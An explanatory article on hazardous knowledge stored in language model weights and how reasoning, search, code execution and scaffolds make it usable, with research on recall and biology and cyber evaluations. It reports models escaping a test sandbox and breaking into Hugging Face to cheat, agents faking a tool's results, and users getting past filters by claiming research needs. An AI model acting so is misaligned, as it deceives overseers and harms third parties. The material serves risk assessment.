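# Dangerous knowledge stored in AI models: what happens when new capabilities are added, and whether safeguards can contain it

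## What is the worry about knowledge stored in AI models?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of writing to produce text. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. Besides grammar and style, training stores in a model much of the knowledge in that writing, including history, recipes, tax law, the biology of viruses, and how computer networks work. Some of this knowledge could help someone do serious harm. The leading AI developers therefore test new models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to help decide how strongly to safeguard each one.

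The worry is that a model judged harmless in such a test may later become hazardous without learning any new dangerous facts. A model may hold dangerous knowledge but be unable to use it because it recalls the pieces unreliably, cannot put them in order, or loses its way over a long task. Testers may then correctly find that it gives no real help. If the model later gains an ability, perhaps because its developer trains it to reason for longer or somebody connects it to tools, it may become able to use the knowledge it already had.

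### How the knowledge gets in

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. During training, the model makes predictions and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights store whatever the model retains from its training text, but people can't read through and edit them as they could a list of facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood.

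In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers gather text and other material from across the internet, filter it to some degree, and train the model on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" contains a broad range of information. All later training is called post-training. A developer may train the model further on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer, or reward correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, where a machine can check the result. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A developer can then build a scaffold around the finished model, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools such as a web browser, keep notes and work through many steps.

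Models learn most of their facts during pretraining, and the later stages mostly change what they do with them, though further training on specialist text can also add knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining data, but that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. If that is right, much recent progress has come from the kind of change that could make knowledge a model already had usable.

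Leaving the dangerous parts out of the training text is hard because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both medicine and weapons, or for both defending a computer network and attacking it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on training models to handle such material, gives the standard example. The facts that make vaccine development possible also make it easier to create biological threats, and the two uses share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so a keyword filter cannot tell them apart. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity across Google DeepMind's models, makes the same point about antidotes in *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report on biological risk published in The Irish Times. The overlap is even greater in computer security, because attackers and defenders both start by looking for the flaw. A model trained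 on most of the world's public text takes in immunology, toxicology and published security research. Researchers have still tried to remove some of this knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether removing flagged documents from the training text leaves a model durably without one chosen body of knowledge.

### Knowing, applying, being willing, having the means

If a tester asks a model for help with something dangerous and gets nothing useful back, the tester can't tell why from that result alone. The model may lack the facts, have them but be unable to apply them, or decline because of its training. A model may also give a good answer that the person receiving it has no way of carrying out. People often confuse these four situations, and a harmless example helps to distinguish them.

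A car overheats because the gasket under its cylinder head has failed. A trainee who has memorized the workshop manual can recite the tightening figure for every bolt in the engine, but he may not be able to work out what is wrong because he can't apply what he knows. An experienced mechanic who has never seen this make doesn't know the figures, but with the manual she can finish the repair by evening. Her colleague has both the figures and the skill, but he turns the job down because the owner also wants the exhaust filter removed, which is illegal where he works. He still knows how to do the work, and a customer with a better story might persuade him. None of the three can do the repair at the roadside without a jack or a spanner. A man who inherited a fully equipped garage but knows nothing about engines has only the equipment.

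In a language model, *stored knowledge* is everything that the weights encode from training, whether or not the model can recall and apply it. *Usable knowledge* is the part that the model can recall and apply when someone asks. The trainee struggles because they have far more stored knowledge than usable knowledge. "Willingness" is shorthand for how post-training disposes a model to comply or decline, and doesn't imply an inner life. Means include the tools that a scaffold gives the model and the user's own money, equipment and laboratory.

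Each of these gaps closes in a different way, so it matters which one made a model look safe. Training in step-by-step reasoning helps a model apply what it already knows, and web search gives it facts it lacks. A model that withholds information may release it to a user who gives a convincing reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who got past safety filters by claiming that they needed the information for legitimate research.

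AI models trained on text may have learned some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory. The same assessment cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The test was written, so it did not measure the ability to carry out laboratory work. But the result suggests that some of what experts consider tacit knowledge has been described in text and is now stored in model weights.

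### Two routes to harm

On the first route, a person misuses the model to get knowledge or skill they lack, but supplies the intention and usually the means themselves. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described cases of possible misuse in a September 2026 report. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the company reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 distinct research efforts that concerned it. The people in its five detailed case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic admitted that it could not be certain whether they meant harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes one case in which a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for research that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. Such research can lead to vaccines,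 but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the activity without waiting to find out which kind of research this was.

Anthropic also said it tightened its rules because its newer models can give a skilled user more help with dangerous biology. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not help such a user much, so the company had guarded them more lightly against that use. This is close to a pure case of the worry, but successive models may differ in what they learned as well as in how well they use it, and Anthropic's comparison can't separate the two. The danger also depends on the user, because a model that supplies what any professional knows can be dangerous in a beginner's hands and still be of little use to a professional. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached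 a dangerous level of ability, and the concern across the industry at the time was help for novices.

The second route is for the model itself to act, using tools that a scaffold gives it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens with the clearest case so far. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, gained internet access, and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The operators had wanted to measure hacking skill and had not intended the models to use it on a real company.

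CSIS uses the incident to distinguish misalignment from danger, which people often confuse. A model is misaligned if it doesn't behave as its developers and users intend, and dangerous if it brings some actor, possibly itself, materially closer to a harmful outcome. An obedient model that helps a malicious user is dangerous but not misaligned. The Hugging Face models were both misaligned and dangerous. Stored knowledge matters whether a user or the model acts on it, but the barriers to harm differ. A user may lack the skill or knowledge to carry out accurate advice, which protects other people. When the model acts for itself, that protection disappears, leaving only any limits the operators have put on its tools and access.

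CSIS calls the July incident an early example of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that phrase only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, it judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. The incident does not obviously meet the stricter definition, but it makes the assumption that a model cannot act on what it knows much less safe in cybersecurity than it was a year earlier.

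### Why biology and cybersecurity supply most of the evidence

Discussions of catastrophic misuse often use the abbreviation CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Developers use the category when they set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. Some of the four fields depend on knowledge more than others do.

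CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, which each actor tries to reach with a ladder made of money, expertise, materials, staff and access. Actors start with some of the rungs, and a model can add more. For nuclear weapons, the rungs a model can add leave most actors far below the gate, because an explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges or fissile material. A state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry might gain more. In biology, know-how makes up a larger share of the ladder, though how much larger is disputed. Some experts think the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials, and of carrying out complex procedures, would still stop most novices. People who work on the problem respond with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed 13 people.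 They fear that AI will lower the barriers for the next such group. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones.

Cybersecurity is different because almost every step from knowledge to attack is digital. Models train heavily on computer code, a machine can check whether an exploit works, and an attacker needs only the terminal that a programmer uses. Researchers can therefore watch a model carry out an attack in a closed environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders benefit from the same ability. CSIS reports that the AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

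Nobody can run the equivalent experiment in biology. A complete test would mean letting a person make a biological weapon, as Steph Guerra of the think tank Rand points out in the report that The Irish Times carried. Researchers instead use written tests and harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and treaties and secrecy rules limit what they may attempt or publish. So although there is plenty of evidence in biology, it is indirect. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says in the same article that scientists have not agreed on the level of risk. The United Kingdom has nevertheless set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports, up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

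The worry in biology concerns both language models, which learn mostly from text, and biological design tools, which learn from genetic sequences and molecular structures. Running these design tools used to require expertise, but language-model agents can now operate some of them for a user. Giving a language model access to a design tool therefore adds to the model's capabilities.

### Where the idea came from

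The older half of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared person needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent possibility, even one already published, because this shortens an adversary's search through the many ways of doing harm.

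Two of these hazards apply directly to language models. The attention hazard suggests that a model can do harm even by repeating what is already on the internet, contrary to a common reply. Finding the right material and seeing how it fits together is part of the work, and a model can do some of that work for a novice. With the idea hazard, the danger of a piece of information depends on the ability of whoever holds it. In Bostrom's definition, the risk comes from information reaching people. A trained model already acquired the information during pretraining, and the risk can grow because the model becomes more able.

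*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) applied this kind of concern to chatbots. It reported that students without scientific training had obtained knowledge relevant to causing pandemics from models whose post-training was supposed to prevent it. The paper proposed that developers remove the most dangerous publications from the training text, and that outside specialists evaluate any model larger than GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) before its public release.

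A model's abilities can also grow while its store of knowledge stays the same. In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) argued that these models seem to know so much because they draw on the knowledge and intelligence crystallised in human writing. A model produces each piece of a word in a single pass through the network, which leaves plenty of room for something like looking up an answer but very little for working one out. He compared this to the way most people recall that three times seven is twenty-one but need many steps on paper to do long division. A model that can only recall is weak at tasks that need such intermediate steps, which scaffolds and further training enable it to carry out.

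Cotton-Barratt thought scaffolding looked like a much safer way to make a model act than training it for success at a task. A scaffolded system writes out its plans in words that people can read, whereas such training may build in aims that nobody can inspect. He also concluded that a base model has no fixed latent potential that limits what a scaffold can achieve with it. A scaffold is software, and could in principle contain a complete reasoning program of its own, however impractical that would be. On that view, even a perfect inventory of what a model has stored would not put an upper limit on what someone could build around it.

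## How can a model hold knowledge that it cannot yet use?

Nobody has an inventory of what a model has stored, and quizzing the model is a poor way to compile one, because a wrong answer can have two causes. Suppose a model can't name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Its weights may not contain the fact, or they may contain it in a form that this question doesn't bring out, so that the same model answers correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test that separates the two causes. The paper uses *encoding* to mean that the weights hold a fact and *recall* to mean that the model can produce it in answer to a question. For single facts, these correspond closely to stored and usable knowledge.

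### Stored facts and recalled facts

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text, and had a language model write ten questions about each. Two questions test encoding. They give the model being tested the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, and the model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. This resembles the context in which the fact appeared during training, so the model should produce the fact if its weights hold it at all. Four more questions, all worded differently, test recall without the article. Two ask about the fact in the order the article states it (where did the band first play?), and two ask in reverse (which band first played there?). The last four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

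Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with "thinking" on and eight times with it off, about 4.5 million answers in all. Thinking here means that the model writes out intermediate text before it gives its answer. Developers train recent models to do this, and older ones do it if the prompt tells them to work step by step. Another model then marked the answers. The grade of a question q is the share of correct answers among those that the marker could clearly call right or wrong:

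g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

If a model gives five right answers, two wrong ones and one too vague to mark, the question's grade, g(q), is 5/7, or about 0.71. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5. Under the paper's definitions, a model encodes a fact if at least one of the two encoding questions passes with thinking off, and it knows the fact only if all four recall questions pass. The standard for encoding is lower because one success is enough to show that the fact is somewhere in the weights, whereas a model that knows a fact should be able to answer whichever way round the question is asked.

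That standard of knowing is too strict for judging misuse. Someone looking for dangerous information needs only one question that works, and can keep trying. A patient user could get some of the facts that the study counts as out of reach.

The strongest models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25 to 33% (the paper's detailed results give 26 to 34%), and with thinking they still missed 11 or 12%. Larger size mostly improved storage. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from one billion weights to 27 billion cut the share of facts not encoded from 85% to 23%, but the share encoded and not recalled grew, to as much as 40% without thinking. Making a model bigger can therefore increase the amount of knowledge it holds but can't use.

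As an illustration, with round numbers close to the measured ones, a model might encode 960 of 1,000 facts but directly know only 660. The other 300 are in its weights, but it can't recall them. If adding the capability to think lets it recall half of those, it can use 810 facts without having learned any new ones. A tester who examined the model earlier, with thinking off, would have correctly counted 660.

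Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not directly know, at least in models trained to think. It recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. This difference is the main reason to believe that thinking retrieves stored facts rather than working them out from scratch. It isn't conclusive, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out. But each question is about a single fact, and most leave very little to deduce.

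Gemini 3 Pro encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking improved recall more for rare facts, adding about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for popular ones.

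GPT-5 also had trouble with reversed questions. It directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Researchers had known of this weakness for some years as the "reversal curse". In *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk on what models can conclude without written reasoning, Evans (2023) described training models on an invented fact, that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". The models could say who Daphne Barrington was, but when asked who directed the film, they were no more likely to give her name than a random one. This was true even of a model with 175 billion weights.

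Calderon and colleagues think the reversal curse is a failure of recall, since their models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better, when they chose the answer from a list of four. That fits their results but may not explain the earlier ones, because a fact about a real band has probably appeared online in both orders, while the models in Evans's experiment had seen the invented fact in only one.

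### Why reasoning helps with a simple fact

Step-by-step reasoning has an obvious use in algebra, but it is odd that it also helps a model recall a fact such as where a band first played, which involves no steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using three models that can run with reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers must come from how the model uses what it has stored. They tested the models on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions.

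Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. (A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so asking again can produce a different answer.) If each attempt has probability p of being right and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer that comes up only once in a hundred attempts therefore has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. If reasoning merely made fairly likely answers likelier, its advantage would shrink as k grew, because a model without reasoning would catch up given enough attempts. But when Gekhman and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts, the advantage persisted and often widened. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled, for instance with Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models, on SimpleQA-Verified. They conclude that reasoning brings out answers that are "effectively unreachable"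 without it, though an answer that never appears in 100 attempts might still appear in 10,000.

A high pass@k is more useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. In computer security, a machine can often check the answers, so a hundred attempts with one success may be as good as a single correct reply. A beginner in biology has no comparable way to check a hundred conflicting answers.

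Reasoning helps partly because writing anything before the answer gives the model extra computation. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes another pass through the network. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt was still higher than with no reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified it rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, and on EntityQuestions it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so some of the gain came from the length. In one case, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but corrected this to 2018 when it had a long filler text to process first.

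This slightly complicates Cotton-Barratt's contrast between looking an answer up and working it out, because looking an answer up can also take more than one pass.

Filler never helped as much as real reasoning, however. On SimpleQA-Verified, its benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens, and adding more made results worse. The rest of the gain comes from the content of the reasoning. When a model reasons about a factual question, it tends to write down related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash misnamed the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and named him correctly. The researchers then extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. Given the names of the first nine kings, for example, the model correctly named the tenth.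 These short lists of facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked considerably better than meaningless text of the same length.

The drawback of reasoning before answering is that the model may invent some of the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every piece of reasoning they had sampled. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning whose facts were all correct led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when it contained at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the gap was wider, 71.1% compared with 32.2%. Hard questions could explain some of this, since they might lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore also compared reasoning with and without false facts on the same question, and the difference remained but was smaller.

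Reasoning makes more knowledge usable, but the user can't tell from a confident final answer whether the facts in the reasoning were correct. Checking those facts would help somewhat. In a simulation that kept only reasoning with correct facts, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 31.3%.

### Inferring what no document states

A model may also end up with knowledge that was never written down in its training text. In his 2023 talk, Evans suggested that if developers removed information about how to build weapons but left in the underlying science and engineering, the model might be able to work out what was missing. If models turned out to be bad at this, he said, they could reach new conclusions only by writing out their reasoning, which people or other models could read and use to stop a dangerous plan early.

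Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran a harmless test of the gap-filling idea. They invented a label, "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 further on thousands of statements giving the approximate distance between City 50337 and various known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but no statement said so, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single distance gave much of a clue. They then asked the model which city it was, without including any of the distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Across five hidden cities (the others were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When given a choice between the local food and foods from neighbouring countries, it put 57% probability on the correct one.

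Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained only on input-output pairs could write down the rule connecting them, if the rule was as simple as adding 14. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips gave some indication of how biased the coin was. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, again without letting it reason in writing. This suggests the trained model had stored the answer in its weights during training, rather than recalling the examples and combining them when asked.

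The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models faced with complicated patterns. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complex rules, and when the examples came from a mixture of two unlabelled rules, it identified the pair better than chance but poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, so the ability may grow with scale, although the two models may have differed in more than size. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in ways that mattered for safety, because those would need to be much more complex. The experiment also gave the model unusual help by training it on thousands of tidy statements related to one hidden fact. Ordinary training text is messier but far more varied, and that variety might help or hinder the model. Still, the result shows that a developer who filters the training text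 can't assume that a model lacks a fact just because no document contains it.

### Combining facts learned separately

Although a model can work out Paris from a set of distances, models often have trouble joining two facts that they already know. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on invented facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models could repeat each fact perfectly. They generally answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though their training had included hundreds of worked examples about other characters.

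The order in which a network stores facts could explain part of the difficulty, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. A network works through its layers in order, so to answer in one pass it has to look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than the one that holds her birthplace. If the facts are stored in the opposite order, it finds her name too late to use it. If that were the whole problem, roughly half the questions should have worked by luck, but none did reliably. Forcing the facts into the right order, which the researchers did by training the earlier layers on one set and the later layers on the other, made no useful difference. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that studies of what happens inside models have found a related fault, in which the linking name often appears after the first step but the later layers fail to use it.

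Models could, however, join the facts without writing out their reasoning if both had appeared in the same training document or one came from pretraining. For example, a model trained on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into either success or failure, since a failure may come from an artificial set-up and a success from having memorized the combined answer.

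Later work with real facts and much newer models finds the same weakness. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as the birth year of the director of "Jaws", after confirming that the model knew every fact involved. With reasoning off, three leading open-weight models got 37 to 64% of the two-step questions right from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the researchers stated the facts in the prompt, using made-up names so that memory couldn't help, the same models got at least 94% right on questions with up to three steps. So stating facts in the prompt can help a model a lot even if it already knows them.

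The limit may not be permanent. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard network answered almost no two-step questions whose linking item had never appeared in a two-step example. They then built three versions of a network that runs through its layers twice and carries the linking item into the second round much as if it had been written down. Two of the versions answered nearly every question, but only when trained solely to predict answers. When the researchers trained them to predict every token, as developers train ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then fell back.

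For now, a model that has to combine several pieces of knowledge depends heavily on writing out the steps. That offers some hope of catching dangerous reasoning by reading it, but the filler experiment shows that a model can do useful work while the text it writes is meaningless.

### From trivia to dangerous know-how

These experiments used harmless information about bands, kings, cities and invented married couples. Extending their results to weapons or laboratory work is an inference, and there are reasons to think it could be wrong in either direction.

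Facts from Wikipedia are about the most likely to be stored in a model's weights, because developers are likely to give the site priority in training and even its least-visited pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. A detail that appears in only a handful of specialist papers may not be in the weights at all, in which case no amount of reasoning will retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to other bodies of text. In their study, however, the rarer facts were the ones that models most often held without being able to recall, and thinking helped most with those facts. If that pattern continues into the specialist literature, which the study did not test, better reasoning would add most in the areas that worry biosecurity experts.

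A procedure also has ordered steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If a procedure has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will produce a completely correct version only about 12% of the time. At 97% accuracy per step, that rises to about 54%. Real procedures are more forgiving than this in some places and less so in others, and a skilled user will notice some of the errors. But the arithmetic suggests that a model that looks useless for a long task could stop looking so after a modest gain in recall. Invented facts also matter much more here than in a quiz, because a single one can ruin the whole procedure instead of losing one mark.

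Researchers could replace some of this inference with measurement. Calderon and colleagues generated their questions automatically and spent about $500 profiling a leading model. They suggest that the same method could work on other collections of text. An evaluator with a properly secured collection of hazardous text could in principle measure how much of it a model has stored but can't yet recall. The evaluator would need a different test to find out whether the model could combine those pieces into something that works.

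## How do new capabilities and tools make stored knowledge more dangerous?

Whether a model can turn its stored knowledge into something that works depends partly on the tools people have connected to it. ChatGPT agent, for example, which OpenAI released in July 2025, came from the same family as o3, the reasoning model that did so well on the written virology test. It could also research a question across many websites, operate a browser by looking at the page, and run programs. OpenAI's safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), compares it with o3 and older models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because ChatGPT agent was a new model and not simply o3 with more tools, and o3 could also browse the web in some of the tests. But it gives a rough idea of what such additions contribute in biology.

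### What each addition supplies

Reasoning lets a model recall facts that it otherwise couldn't and combine facts that it learned separately, as the experiments with kings and film directors showed. If a fact is missing from the weights and the model can't infer it, reasoning won't help.

Search can fill that gap. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, chose ten very hard biology questions that o3 usually got wrong and that required a thorough literature search. Some required a detail that appears in only one publication. ChatGPT agent answered four of the ten, while o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent failed, as o3 had, on hard virology questions that SecureBio had not chosen for their dependence on search. Ten hand-picked questions are a very small test, but the results fit the idea that search mainly supplies the rare details a model is least likely to have stored.

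Stored knowledge also makes search more useful. Somebody who has never heard of a technique can't look it up by name, but a model with broad knowledge may know which papers to look for and which results matter. Search can also find facts that a developer deliberately left out of the training text. OpenAI treats an answer found online as contamination of a test because it often wants to measure what a model can work out for itself. That makes sense for measuring reasoning, but a malicious user wouldn't care where the answer came from.

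Running code lets a model test its ideas. A model that only writes text can't find out whether a program that looks right actually works, but one that can run the program sees any errors and can try again. This helps most in computer security, where the program is the whole task. In biology, code covers only the parts of the work done on a computer. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a task that involved writing code to plan a common laboratory technique, but running the code couldn't show whether anyone would succeed with the technique in a lab.

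Images let a user show the model a failed experiment instead of describing it, which should help beginners most, since they often don't know which details to mention. OpenAI tested this with 350 virology troubleshooting questions that combined text and images. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, but every model tested, including GPT-4o from 2024, beat the average human score of 40%. The models therefore had this ability some time before they had a browser and a terminal.

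Memory and autonomy let a model carry out long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long task eventually exceeds that limit. A scaffold can get round this by having the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. Autonomy also reduces what the user has to know. With a less capable model, the user has to know what to ask next, but two virologists who spent about ten hours probing ChatGPT agent found that it could handle a request with many parts, from background knowledge to experimental design and practical help, in a single interaction.

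Specialised biology models can produce designs that no text contains, such as a new protein sequence. In mid-2025, SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to generate sequences with a design tool. The agent failed to install or run the tool, wrote its own substitute, and presented the output as the tool's real results. Earlier, o3 had done the same after similar failures. Agents can now operate some of these tools, so these failures are not a lasting barrier, but an invented result would still mislead anyone without the expertise to recognise it.

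Overall, the results did not show a large increase in capability. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier model on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. In cybersecurity it was about as good as o3. Seven outside experts rated its biological knowledge close to their own level but found it weaker when it had to act. They also said it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

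OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which is the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It nevertheless decided to treat the model as High and switched on stronger safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements can together move a model past it.

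### Why the danger can rise suddenly

Small improvements can add up faster than they seem to, because many harmful tasks have a long series of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability r, the steps are independent, and all n of them must succeed, then the probability of completing the task is

P = rⁿ

With 20 steps, 90% reliability per step gives the 12% success rate mentioned earlier. An improvement from 80% to 90% per step would raise the success rate from about 1% to 12%, which a tester might not notice in a small number of trials. A further improvement to 99% would raise it to about 82%, so a model that usually failed would now usually succeed.

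This formula assumes that steps fail independently. In practice, failures often occur together, because a model that has misunderstood the task may get most of the steps wrong. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, 90% reliability per step would mean 90% reliability for the whole task. But the formula overestimates the chance of success when a failure makes later steps harder, for example by spoiling material they depend on.

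The formula also assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes. Suppose that it notices a share c of its failed steps, can retry each of those once, and loses nothing by the failure. Its reliability per step becomes

r + (1 − r) × c × r

If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and detects every failure, allowing one retry per step raises its success rate to 99% per step. Its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 12% to 82%, even though its first attempts are no better. The table gives this chance under different assumptions.

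| Reliability per step | No correction | Notices half of its failures | Notices all of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 8% | 44% |
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

Tools that give feedback can matter as much as better knowledge, but they help more in some fields than in others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, finds in *More compute, more capability* that extra computing at run time seems to help agents most where they can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. Laboratory feedback is slower and vaguer. An experiment may fail after two weeks without showing which step went wrong, and the materials may be used up.

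A jump can also happen without a long chain. If a task needs several abilities and a model lacks only one, its results may stay near zero until somebody supplies it. A test that scores only the finished task would show a sudden rise after years of almost no progress. Scoring each ability separately would show the model getting closer during those years.

### How much is an addition worth?

A browser and a reasoning method are hard to compare when they improve a model's scores on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It estimates how many times as much training computing a developer would have needed to reach the same score without the addition. A gain of 5 means that the addition helped as much as training with five times the computing.

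For example, one group taught a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On several tests it then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computing to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing. This figure is a minimum because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and could often tell only that the improved model had overtaken a particular larger one.

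The survey sorts the additions into five kinds, and the examples below come from it. The one-time cost is the cost of extra training as a share of the pretraining cost, and the running cost is a multiple of what the model cost to run before.

| Kind | Example | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
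| Prompting | Telling a model to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent with memory that can learn from its mistakes | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model rates 100 candidate solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better training data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

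Most of the gains in the survey were above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. The computing to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million at the time, so many people who could never build a leading model could still improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers leave a safety buffer below any dangerous level of ability.

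Most additions help with a narrow range of tasks, and the gain depends heavily on the test, so a model with a calculator isn't as good at everything as one trained with 20 times the computing. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training computing on following instructions, and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group. The measure also doesn't separate additions that give a model new facts, such as a browser, from those that only help it use the facts it has, such as step-by-step prompting, and that difference matters here.

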